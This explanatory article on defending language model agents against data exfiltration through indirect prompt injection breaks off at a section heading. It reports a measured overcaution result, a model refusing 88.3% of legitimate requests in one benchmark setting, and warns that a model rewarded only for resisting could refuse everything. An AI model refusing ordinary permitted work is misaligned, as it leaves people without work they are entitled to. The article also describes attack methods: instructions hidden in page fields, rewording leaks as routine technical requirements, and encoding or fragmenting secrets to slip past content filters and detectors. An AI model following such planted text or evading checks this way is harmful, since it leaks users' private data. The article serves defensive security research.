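# Reference monitors and model refusal as defences against data exfiltration by language model agents

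## How an agent leaks data, and two places to stop it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. The model may answer a request with a tool call, which is a structured message asking for a function to be run. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Tools let agents fetch web pages, search mailboxes, query databases and send messages. Many of these agents also read text written by strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in that text which the model then carries out as though the user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. When the planted instructions make the agent send private data to a party who has no right to it, the result is data exfiltration.

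Developers can try to stop such a leak in two places. They can train or instruct the model to decline the harmful call, or they can put a fixed check between the model and its tools, which can make the call fail after the model has attempted it. A model that has learned to refuse still complies some of the time, whereas a fixed check fails when somebody has written the wrong rule or left a route unchecked.

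### From planted text to tool call

Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent holds a private access token, a string that opens one of the user's accounts to anyone who has it, because other tasks require it. It also has a tool that posts data to any address on the web. The page's author has put a line into the description field, a part of the page's code that browsers do not display to readers. According to this line, the assistant must verify its connection before it answers, by sending the token to a certain address. The leak then runs as follows:

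1. The user asks for the summary. Nothing in the request is harmful.
2. The agent's software fetches the page and copies its text, description field included, into the context window, the single stretch of text from which the model works. The user's request, the token and the attacker's line now sit side by side.
3. The model produces a tool call that posts the token to the attacker's address.
4. The software runs the call, and the attacker's server records the token.
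5. The model writes a summary, and the user reads an ordinary answer.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this case. They gave a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a fixed request to summarise a page, and hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. In 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), a request reached the server that stood in for the attacker's. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer to the user contained no trace of the leak, so a safety check on the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view in the context window and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was minimal. The 88% is therefore no guide to how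 often larger commercial models comply. The experiment does show that instructions hidden in a page can make an agent leak data through a tool call, even when its answer to the user shows no sign of the leak.

Step 3 is possible because the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is processing. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, point out that trusted and untrusted text reach the model as one stream of tokens (word fragments). Even the markers that label text as coming from the system or the user are tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Safety training teaches models to refuse openly malicious requests, but planted instructions usually look routine. The model also can't determine from an instruction's text whether the user has authorised the action, because that is a fact about the deployment.

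The leak in this example requires three things, which Willison (2025) identifies in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data (here, the token), exposure to untrusted content (the page), and the ability to communicate externally (the posting tool). Each is an ordinary feature, and a single product can easily combine all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues, which anyone may file; read private repositories; and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private contents out.

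An agent can also send data out without a tool made for sending it. It can put the secret in the address of an image it loads from an attacker's server, or in a link it offers the user to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such leaks between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound path, which works even if the model is still just as likely to follow planted text.

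### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this kind of failure and illustrated it with a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

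No single piece of code was plainly at fault. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and the user who ran it, and it could not state which one a given write relied on. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would write to the file without using its own authority.

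An agent under injection is a deputy of this kind. It holds the user's authority, through the token and the right to use the posting tool, and exercises it for the attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says that the agent has authorisation, but nobody intended this use of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between the agent and the compiler. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, sub-agents and outside services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's user had to supply a file name explicitly.

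The same work describes an example in which a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

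Identity checks are therefore of little use here. In the running example, too, the request comes from the user's own agent, through a tool that the agent is allowed to use. To stop the leak, a check has to examine what the call would do, above all which data it would send and to whom.

Usage of the term varies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks an agent with administrative access to list everyone's salary. The user gains from the agent's confusion in such cases. The wider sense of the term covers exfiltration by injection, in which the user is the victim.

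### Refusal and the reference monitor

Model-side refusal is the acting model's decision not to make a harmful tool call. Developers train the model to refuse, or prompt it to, for example by telling it to treat web content as data and never as commands. Either way, the same computation that processes the attacker's text also produces the decision.

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy, the set of rules that allow or deny calls. The idea comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The threat that concerned Anderson's panel was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program on the machine. The panel did not propose to make such programs well behaved. It proposed to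 check every reference that a program made to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user was allowed to do. The mechanism that performs the check had to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamperproof, since a program that can alter the check can remove it.
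- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. GCOS III mostly ran with that check suspended, including when it performed input and output for a user's program, so the system broke the first requirement. GCOS III could not itself count as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

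In an agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted program. A monitor on the posting tool does little if the agent can also send data from a command line, so the monitor has to check every sink, meaning every tool call through which data can leave. The model must also be unable to edit the policy, for instance with a tool that writes files. The size requirement rules out a second language model as the monitor, because nobody can completely analyse billions of learned parameters. The components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold are called the trusted base, which includes the monitor, its policy and the software that routes calls through it, but not the acting model.

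*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that are still in use. Complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, which restates Anderson's first requirement. Least privilege requires every program to run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs. An agent that only summarises pages does not need to post data, so under least privilege it would not have the tool for posting, which would remove the third of Willison's ingredients.

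Some tasks need outbound traffic, and for these the principle of fail-safe defaults applies, which is to deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in a list of permissions blocks legitimate access, which users soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been denied, which may go unseen. For an agent, the corresponding policy is a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the hosts or recipients to which it may send data.

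### The two factors

A leak through a monitored tool requires two events. The model has to propose the call and the monitor has to admit it, so that

P(leak) = P(model proposes the call) × P(monitor admits the call, given that the model proposed it).

Refusal lowers the first factor, and a monitor bounds the second without reading the attacker's words. In the running example, the monitor compares the destination of the post with the allow-list, so the result doesn't depend on how plausible the planted line is or how many drafts the attacker wrote.

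In one part of their experiment, Lan and colleagues counted attempts and blocked attempts separately, with 30 runs for each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the model attempted the leak | Attempts blocked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
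| Domain allow-list | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The warning prevented a third of the attempts, and the tags on their own prevented none. Under the allow-list, the model attempted the leak in every run, but no data reached the attacker. Thirty runs without a leak would be weak evidence alone, since they are compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 10%. The mechanism is better evidence, because the attacker's domain was not on the list and no wording on the page could change that. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups who tested systems by trying to break into them. He wrote that when a team fails, the security of the system is unknown.

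Lan and colleagues also tested a blocklist, which rejected numeric addresses, certain suspicious domain endings, and any address whose path contained a word such as "steal" or "collect". Like the allow-list, it stopped every attempt. But the leaking requests that they describe used a path named "collect", and an attacker could have chosen another name. Only the allow-list's result therefore carries over to an attacker who knows the rule.

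### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that yields in 1% of attempts withstands 100 attempts in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it yields at least once with probability of about 63%. That probability reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 99% after about 460. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers the probability at 100 attempts to 9.5%, but it is 63% again at 1,000. If the model yields with probability p per attempt and a monitor admits a fraction q of the proposed calls, the probability of a leak within n attempts is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. For a call that the policy forbids, q is zero, so the probability of a leak is zero for every n.

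Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to defeat a mechanism. This is easy to calculate for a four-letter password, which has only 456,976 possible combinations. Other mechanisms may be logically impossible to defeat by systematic trial, so an intruder has to wait for a hardware failure or find an error in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. The effort needed to defeat refusal can be estimated, as with the password, but a monitor is more like the other mechanisms, so its security is hard to quantify.

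The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays constant, which may not hold in real attacks. Attempts are rarely independent. If a model always yields in one deployment out of a hundred and never in the other 99, its average rate is also 1%, but repeating the attack against any one deployment gains the attacker nothing. Measured rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which rise from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred, whereas independent attempts would give over 99%. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who studies each failure and revises the text may raise p as the attempts go on. It illustrates how a small rate can accumulate, but it should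 not be used as a forecast for any particular model.

A monitor reduces the chance of a leak to zero only if it checks every route out, its code is correct, and the policy forbids the leak. Bhattarai and Vu guarantee that if the authorisation function is correct and complete, no model output can cause a denied action to run, though the model may still suggest it. A deterministic monitor either always blocks a particular call or always allows it, so an attacker who knows the policy will look for calls that it always allows.

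An allow-list leaves some room for that search. Lan and colleagues mention compromised legitimate sites, abandoned subdomains that an attacker has taken over, and trusted sites that forward requests elsewhere. Harm can also occur without a forbidden call. A user who is allowed to send email can send something damaging, and a poisoned page can produce a misleading summary. Bhattarai and Vu therefore claim only authorisation security (preventing actions that the policy denies), not safety in general. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that focusing on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can create false confidence in the whole system.

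### Why a detector is not a monitor

These defences differ in two ways that discussions often merge. They may sit inside or outside the acting model, and they may decide by fixed rules that people can inspect or by a learned judgement about text. Refusal is inside and learned, while a reference monitor is outside and rule-based. A detector, a separate model or classifier that judges whether a text is an attack, is outside but learned. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that builds agent-security tools, group detectors with trained refusal as "in-band" defences because both work on the channel that carries the attack. The grouping is sound as regards guarantees, but it omits that developers can add or replace a detector without retraining the acting model.

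Bhattarai and Vu argue that learned filters have the same limit as learned refusal. If a classifier separates commands from data by their content alone, and an attacker writes that content, then some text exists that the classifier will misclassify. They give only a proof sketch and don't estimate how hard such text is to find.

Attackers can sometimes evade a detector easily. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which a detector called Attention Tracker perfectly distinguished attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of another set of attacks. When the attackers added only separator tokens, it missed all of them.

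A detector lowers the second factor in the two-factor formula but does not reduce it to zero. If a model yields in 1% of attempts and a detector misses 5% of the resulting calls, the chance of a leak per attempt is 0.05%. That is a large improvement, but if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak over 1,000 attempts is still about 39%. The detector may also miss more than 5%, since wording that gets past the model may get past the detector too. Willison makes the same criticism of commercial products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

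A language model can be made deterministic by switching off its randomness, so that the same input always gives the same output, but an attacker can still vary the input until the output changes. A keyword filter is deterministic in a fuller sense, because it follows rules that anyone can read, and it sits outside the model. But if it blocks addresses that contain the word "password" or the usual prefix of a secret key, an attacker can have the model encode the secret or send it in pieces. Lan and colleagues sent it in four-character fragments, each of which could pass for harmless telemetry.

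An allow-list also checks something the attacker chose, in this case the destination. Unlike the keyword filter, it allows only destinations where the attacker receives nothing, provided that the listed sites are sound.

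## An experiment that reworded the same leak

Unlike a destination check, a model's refusal depends on how an attacker phrases the planted request. Rahman and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *The Framing Gap* by keeping the leak the same and changing only the wording of the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o never leaked the secret when the planted text openly asked for it. When the text presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, some wordings succeeded in every trial.

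### The set-up

The agent had to summarise a web page. Its context window also held a canary secret, an invented string that grants no access and serves only to detect leaks. The prompt included a policy requiring the model to keep the string confidential. The tools were mocks, so no real data was at risk. Rahman and Kim paired poisoned pages with clean ones, which let them attribute leaks to the planted text. They counted a leak when the secret appeared in anything the agent sent out, including its reply.

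In each trial, the agent read the page and chose one action, and then the trial ended. An agent in real use would continue, and might try another route after a blocked call or send a secret in several parts.

The experiment used ten classes of overt attack, which were direct requests for the secret, and eight reworded variants, which presented the same leak as something the agent needed to do to finish its task. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a leak. Each figure is based on 80 to 200 trials.

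| Model | Overt attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o's 40% is an average over the eight variants, some of which worked every time, so the rest must have worked much less often. Mistral 7B was the only one of the six models that rewording barely affected, and it leaked the most under overt attack. Resistance to overt attacks did not predict how much difference rewording made, though six models are too few to establish a pattern.

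All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Mousseau's *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection* made a similar comparison that included several newer models. When the trap was obvious, 37% of the models sent the credential to the attacker, and 73% did when the request resembled an internal compliance procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 and two other Anthropic models resisted both versions, while GPT-5 resisted only the obvious one. This evidence is weak because the credential was in the same document as the planted request, each model seems to have answered only once per version, and Mousseau uses the result to argue for a supervision tool that he builds.

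A more careful test also found that wording matters, but it did not find that a matter-of-fact tone always helps the attacker. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied the style of the planted request to GPT-4o mini over 20 scenarios. A plain instruction succeeded in 25% of them, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. Rashidi calls this range statistically insignificant, but compared each style only with a third, a claim of authority, which succeeded in 60%. Comparing 5 successes in 20 directly with 15 in 20 gives p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test, although choosing the two extremes after seeing the results exaggerates the significance of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the authority wording, carried out none of the attacks, partly because it called tools less readily and so did not always encounter the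 planted text.

Some newer models resist requests that GPT-4o would probably have followed. Rahman and Kim's experiment remains relevant to how these models are tested, because a model can score 0% on a fixed set of overt attacks and still leak often when somebody rewrites them.

### What rewording costs the attacker

A gap of this kind matters more if attackers can find it without great skill. Rahman and Kim paraphrased a request that already worked. A single paraphrase succeeded 52% of the time on average. The success rate rose to 82% for an attacker who could try two wordings and 96% for one who could try three.

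The success rates of the paraphrases had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50 possible with a mean of 52%. Most paraphrases must therefore have worked either nearly always or hardly ever. An attacker whose wording has failed is much more likely to succeed by changing it than by repeating it.

If the attempts were independent, at least one of two wordings would succeed 77% of the time, and at least one of three 89%. The measured success rates rise faster than this. Drawing wordings without repeats from a pool of about six would produce such a curve. If that is how the figures arose, the 96% is based on very few texts.

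Swapping one detail in a proven template succeeded in up to 60% of trials, but writing a new page around a new pretext failed in all 130. Rahman and Kim conclude that the reusable part of an attack is the template. This seems right, and it means that someone who copies a published template needs almost no skill. It also means that 40% is not the success rate of routine-sounding requests in general, because the eight reworded variants are a selection of pretexts, most of which nobody could replace at will.

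### Confusion or a defeated refusal

GPT-4o's leak has two possible explanations. The model may have identified the request as a breach of confidentiality but been persuaded to comply. Or it may have treated the planted requirement as part of its task, without identifying it as something to refuse.

To separate these explanations, Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality policy from the prompt. If the reworded requests worked by overcoming the policy, they should have worked much better without it. The leak rate on reworded attacks rose from 31.9% with the policy to 38.1% without it, while the rate on overt attacks stayed at 0%. Rahman and Kim infer that the policy had little effect on the reworded attacks and that the model confused instructions with data.

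The measured difference is 6 points, with 160 trials per condition. Treating the trials as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 17 points, so the policy may have done nothing or prevented a fair number of leaks. Two separate runs of the same attacks on the same model under the same policy also differed by more than 6 points (31.9% and 40% in the table above).

The inference also has a gap. Removing the policy removed only the developer's instructions. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o remained, and it was evidently enough to stop the overt attacks without any policy. The reworded requests may have worked because they did not resemble the attacks that the model had learned to refuse. They would then still have bypassed refusal, but refusal that came from training rather than from the policy. Rahman and Kim themselves write, in discussing the differences between models, that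 their data are consistent with a bypassed refusal.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) independently supports the confusion account. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model might ignore a planted command. The model may perceive that the text came from a web page and carries no authority, or it may have memorised what such attacks look like. Only the first would protect it against unfamiliar wording.

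Ye and colleagues measured perception with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages placed inside different role markers, the tags that mark text as coming from the user, a tool or another source. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. When text was written in the style of a user but marked as tool output, the probes still assigned a probability of 76–88% to the user role. Style outweighed the marker in all four models the researchers examined.

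The researchers then wrapped a single file-exfiltration command in 212 templates, which differed mainly in the source they gave for the text. Across 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least resemblance to the user role, and 70% where it measured the most. Because the command was always the same, familiarity with it cannot explain the difference.

This makes confusion more plausible as a cause of leaks in general. It is less direct evidence about GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The manipulations also differed, since Ye and colleagues changed who seemed to be speaking and Rahman and Kim changed what the leak seemed to be for.

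### A broader policy and a separate detector

Rahman and Kim rewrote the confidentiality policy to list the kinds of action the agent must not take with the secret and to forbid disclosure "in any form". GPT-4o then leaked in none of 120 trials. The confusion account does not easily explain this result. If the model simply could not tell the page's instructions from its own, a longer policy should not have helped this much. It seems that GPT-4o could apply the policy once the policy clearly covered the action, but did not work out unaided that a supposed technical requirement was a disclosure.

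The protection depended on the catch-all phrase "in any form". Without it, a policy that still listed the specific actions looked thorough but allowed leaks in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%).

There is also little evidence on how well the full clause works against new pretexts. Rahman and Kim tried several that it did not name, but these had failed even under the original policy, so they could not show whether the clause generalises. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a similar clause through a harder test. They placed a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models, with an order never to reveal it and to refuse anyone who asked for it "in any form". An attacking agent, steered by a researcher, obtained the code from 296 of them. That attacker conversed with the model directly and adapted to its answers, which is easier than planting one text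 on a page. The two results are compatible, but the second is a reason not to assume that the 0% would hold wherever the phrase is used.

Instructions that make a model more cautious can also stop it from doing its work. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of agents that receive phishing messages, illustrates this trade-off in a newer model, although with a different attack. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of phishing runs in one setting and 1.8% in another, where the agent worked more autonomously. It refused 6.6% of legitimate requests in the first setting and 88.3% in the second. A low leak rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

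Rahman and Kim also tested GPT-4o mini as a separate detector, whose only job was to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, transmit or otherwise pass on a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, so it could evidently recognise these requests when asked to look for them. As the acting agent, the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of reworded trials.

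Rahman and Kim call the detector's 100% score an upper bound because its prompt described the behaviour being tested. They also did not test the detector against attackers who tailor their text to it.

### The same pages in ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim had accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), without the safeguards that a consumer product adds. To see whether the attack also worked on a product, they put reworded pages on the public web. Using their own account, they gave ChatGPT an invented secret and later in the same conversation asked it to summarise a page. None of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. In most cases ChatGPT summarised the page and ignored the planted text. On one variant it refused explicitly.

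The cause of this sharp contrast with the API is unknown. Rahman and Kim list five possibilities, including a stricter system prompt, a filter on fetched pages, and a different underlying model. The last deserves particular weight because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, while developers could still use it through the API (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Rahman and Kim published in August and give no date for the product test, so they may have compared GPT-4o with one of its successors. In that case, the product's own safeguards may not have contributed to the difference.

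The test also counted only secrets that appeared in ChatGPT's reply, which went only to the user. The researchers connected no tool that could have sent a secret to anyone else. The 48 trials therefore show that ChatGPT did not follow the instructions on the pages, but not whether it would have protected the data if it had a tool for sending it out.

### SecAlign on a tool-using agent

Some developers have tried to build the missing separation into the model. SecAlign fine-tunes a model to follow the user's instruction over one planted in the data. Rahman and Kim tested a SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B as the decision-maker of a tool-using agent. They put the policy and the task in the channel for instructions, and the fetched page in a separate channel for untrusted input.

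Reworded attacks leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. The ordinary model leaked it in 21.2% when everything shared one channel, and in 38.8% when the page had its own channel but the model had no SecAlign training.

A poor result like this could mean that the researchers had connected SecAlign wrongly, so they ran a positive control, a test that a working defence should pass. They used a standard injection of the kind SecAlign is trained to resist. The ordinary model obeyed it in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none, so the defence was active but did not extend to the earlier requests. Rahman and Kim point out that SecAlign's designers trained it on text tasks and had not claimed that it would guard a secret in a tool-using agent.

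The order of the three figures is harder to interpret. Rahman and Kim attribute it to chance because results varied by about 13 points from run to run, but the gap between 21.2% and 38.8% is wider than that. A separate channel may have made the results worse, and only repeated runs could show whether it did. The cautious conclusion is that SecAlign gave no visible benefit here.

Absolute leak rates in these experiments also depend heavily on the software around the model. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 62.5% of reworded trials in the main experiment and 21.2% in this one, which used the same family of attacks but a different agent framework and a different way of running the model.

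SecAlign's successor does much better on standard tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training cut attack success on InjecAgent, a fixed set of injection tests for agents, from 53.8% to 0.5% for a larger Llama model. It also identifies a flaw in the original method that may help explain the 32.5%. The simulated injections always came at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. A model that has partly learned to distrust instructions because of their position rather than their source would have little defence against a requirement written into the body of a page. This explanation is a conjecture, and Meta-SecAlign's 0.5% comes from fixed attacks, which GPT-4o also resisted until somebody reworded them.

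### What an outside check has to recognise

Rahman and Kim then left the model unchanged and checked what it tried to send. They compared four designs, which are best distinguished by what each must recognise to work.

| Check | What it must recognise | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Literal matching | The secret, character for character | 50.0% over six forms of the secret, against 56.7% with no check |
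| Matching after decoding | The secret in any form that the check can decode | 0% on the same six forms, 33.3% on forms held back from its design |
| Destination allow-list | Whether the receiving host is on the list | 0%, by construction |
| Planner separated from reader | Nothing in the outgoing data | 0% on reworded attacks |

The literal check blocked any post that contained the secret and was addressed to a host other than the trusted one. It also removed the secret from replies. It allowed no leaks in reworded attacks that sent the secret unaltered. This result was almost guaranteed, because the experiment defined a leak as exactly what the check blocks. Rahman and Kim say so, and ran 720 trials mainly to confirm that the models attempted the leak and that the check caught it.

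In a more informative test, one that the check could fail, the researchers changed the planted requests so that the model had to transform the secret before sending it. GPT-4o often did so correctly, and the check, which matched only the literal string, no longer detected the secret. With one form of encoding, the secret got out in every trial.

The improved version undid common transformations before comparing. It stopped every form its designers had foreseen, with an upper confidence bound of 3.1% on the leak rate. It did no better than no check against three encodings they had held back, which leaked the data 33.3% of the time on average. One of the three always succeeded and the other two never did, so the exact figure depends on which encodings the designers chose. The two failed because GPT-4o could not perform one encoding and didn't follow the request for the other, not because the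 check stopped them. A more capable model might have managed both.

Content checks can look better than this when nobody tries to evade them. Lan and colleagues tested a filter for suspicious words and another for random-looking strings, and no secret got past either. With the second filter, the model made no attempts to leak the secret in 30 runs, whereas without defences it had tried every time. They suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings because of the monitoring. But a filter that acts only after the model has produced a call gives the model no reason to change its first attempt, so the lack of attempts may have another cause, such as a difference in how the runs were set up.

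Literal matching can also block harmless messages. This experiment could not show that weakness because it used a canary, a long random string that never occurs in ordinary text. Real private data includes names, amounts and passages of correspondence, which legitimate messages often contain. Rahman and Kim leave the rate of false alarms on such data to later work.

The allow-list avoids both problems because it checks only the destination, which stays the same however the secret is encoded. It also blocks legitimate posts to unlisted hosts, so it suits an agent whose proper destinations are few and known in advance. Rahman and Kim do not estimate how many agents meet that condition, and they could not have done so from their one-step summarising task.

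When an agent must be able to write to new destinations, they recommend tracking the secret from its source. The system would tag the value when it enters and block the release of anything derived from it, in any encoding. This requires access to the agent's internals, which outsiders do not have for a commercial product.

The allow-list's zero leaks and the literal check's zero leaks on plain secrets both follow from how the checks are defined. The allow-list's result is more useful because it still holds when the attacker encodes the secret, while the literal check's does not. It depends only on the listed hosts being sound. Tests are needed to show whether a real deployment meets that condition, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested outside checks against attacks written before the check existed. Many learned defences looked strong when tested this way,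 until attackers adapted to them.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The remaining design does not inspect outgoing data. It arranges the agent so that the component exposed to the attacker has nothing to leak. Rahman and Kim took this idea from CaMeL, a fuller system that also tracks where each value came from, and built only its core:

1. A planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool call. It never sees the page.
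2. A reader receives the page and summarises it. It never holds the secret.

Planted text can therefore change the summary, but it cannot reach the component that chooses the call. On Llama 3.1 8B, the split agent leaked in none of the 100 overt trials, 80 reworded trials or 30 trials with held-back encodings. The reworded trials are more useful evidence that the split prevents leaks, because the unprotected agent in the same set-up leaked in 21.2% of them. The trials with held-back encodings provide no such evidence, because the unprotected agent did not leak in those either.

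This zero is also partly a result of the design, because a reader without the secret cannot disclose it. Rahman and Kim consider the single slip on the planner's side in 100 runs more informative. That slip is hard to reconcile with the reported 0 of 100 unless they counted it separately, but it indicates that the remaining risk lies in the planner, which still handles the secret and can make mistakes without any attacker.

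The separation did little to reduce the agent's usefulness in this task. On clean pages, 9 of 10 summaries named the page's main people and things. Ten pages are a small sample, and summarising is the easiest case for such a design because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains. An agent that has to follow directions in a document would need a controlled way to pass information from the reader back to the planner. Rahman and Kim accept that the full CaMeL system loses considerably more utility on such tasks.

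### Leaks that take several steps

The experiment's largest omission is sequences of actions, because each trial ended after a check had judged one. When a check blocks a working agent's call, the agent receives an error message and may try another way to complete what it treats as its task. An attacker can also ask for the secret in pieces. Rahman and Kim consider both likely ways to break a check that judges each call separately.

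Lan and colleagues, who did split the secret, measured how this affected the attack's success rate. With planted instructions to send the whole secret at once, at least one request reached the attacker's server in 99% of runs. With instructions to send four fragments in separate requests, the figure fell to 77%, because the longer instructions gave the small model more chances to make a mistake. These runs had no defence in place, and the figure of 77% includes runs in which at least one request arrived but not necessarily all four fragments. Even so, the method worked often enough to be practical.

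The fragments are not encoded, so decoding would not help a content check. The check would have to store earlier calls and detect that their contents belong together. An allow-list can check each call separately, because each fragment has the same destination as the whole secret.

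## Trained refusal in frontier models

The six models in Rahman and Kim's experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Developers now train their most capable systems, called frontier models, to ignore planted instructions, and attacks on them succeed much less often. On one standard set of attacks, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The rate is many times higher in some other tests, such as those in which the model controls a web browser, and no training method guarantees an upper limit on it.

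### What the training rewards

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above whatever the tools return. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that taught it to follow lower-ranked instructions when they agreed with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if they were absent when they conflicted. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

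That rule is too strict for some tasks. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation, which consists of instructions on a fetched page. The agent should carry out the step that installs the program and ignore any step that uploads the user's keys. Both steps have the same rank, so the model has to judge what the user wanted.

StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in the same year, gives data its own channel. Reserved tokens mark where the developer's prompt ends and the data begins, and a filter deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. An attacker therefore can't forge the marker, which answers one of Bhattarai and Vu's objections. The model still has to learn to ignore instructions that come after the marker, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples with instructions planted in the data, using the answer to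 the developer's prompt as the target. A model trained this way may still rely on other cues, such as the style of the text. Style outweighed the markers in all four models that Ye and colleagues examined.

SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, trains on pairs of answers. For each poisoned input x, there is a good answer g, which does what the user asked, and a bad answer b, which obeys the planted instruction. Training minimises

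−log σ( β [ log(π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ trains the model only on the good answer, with no example of what to avoid.

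Reinforcement learning can train the model as an agent on simulated tasks with tools. Some of the tools return planted instructions, and the model's reward depends on what it does. This could help with the weakness that Rahman and Kim found in SecAlign, whose training on text tasks did not carry over to an agent with tools. OpenAI uses a second model, GPT-Red, as the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red's training as self-play, with a reward for finding attacks that work. As the agent learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

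According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training is meant to strengthen resistance while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks. The reward has to cover both aims, because a model rewarded only for resisting could get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

### Why none of these methods gives a guarantee

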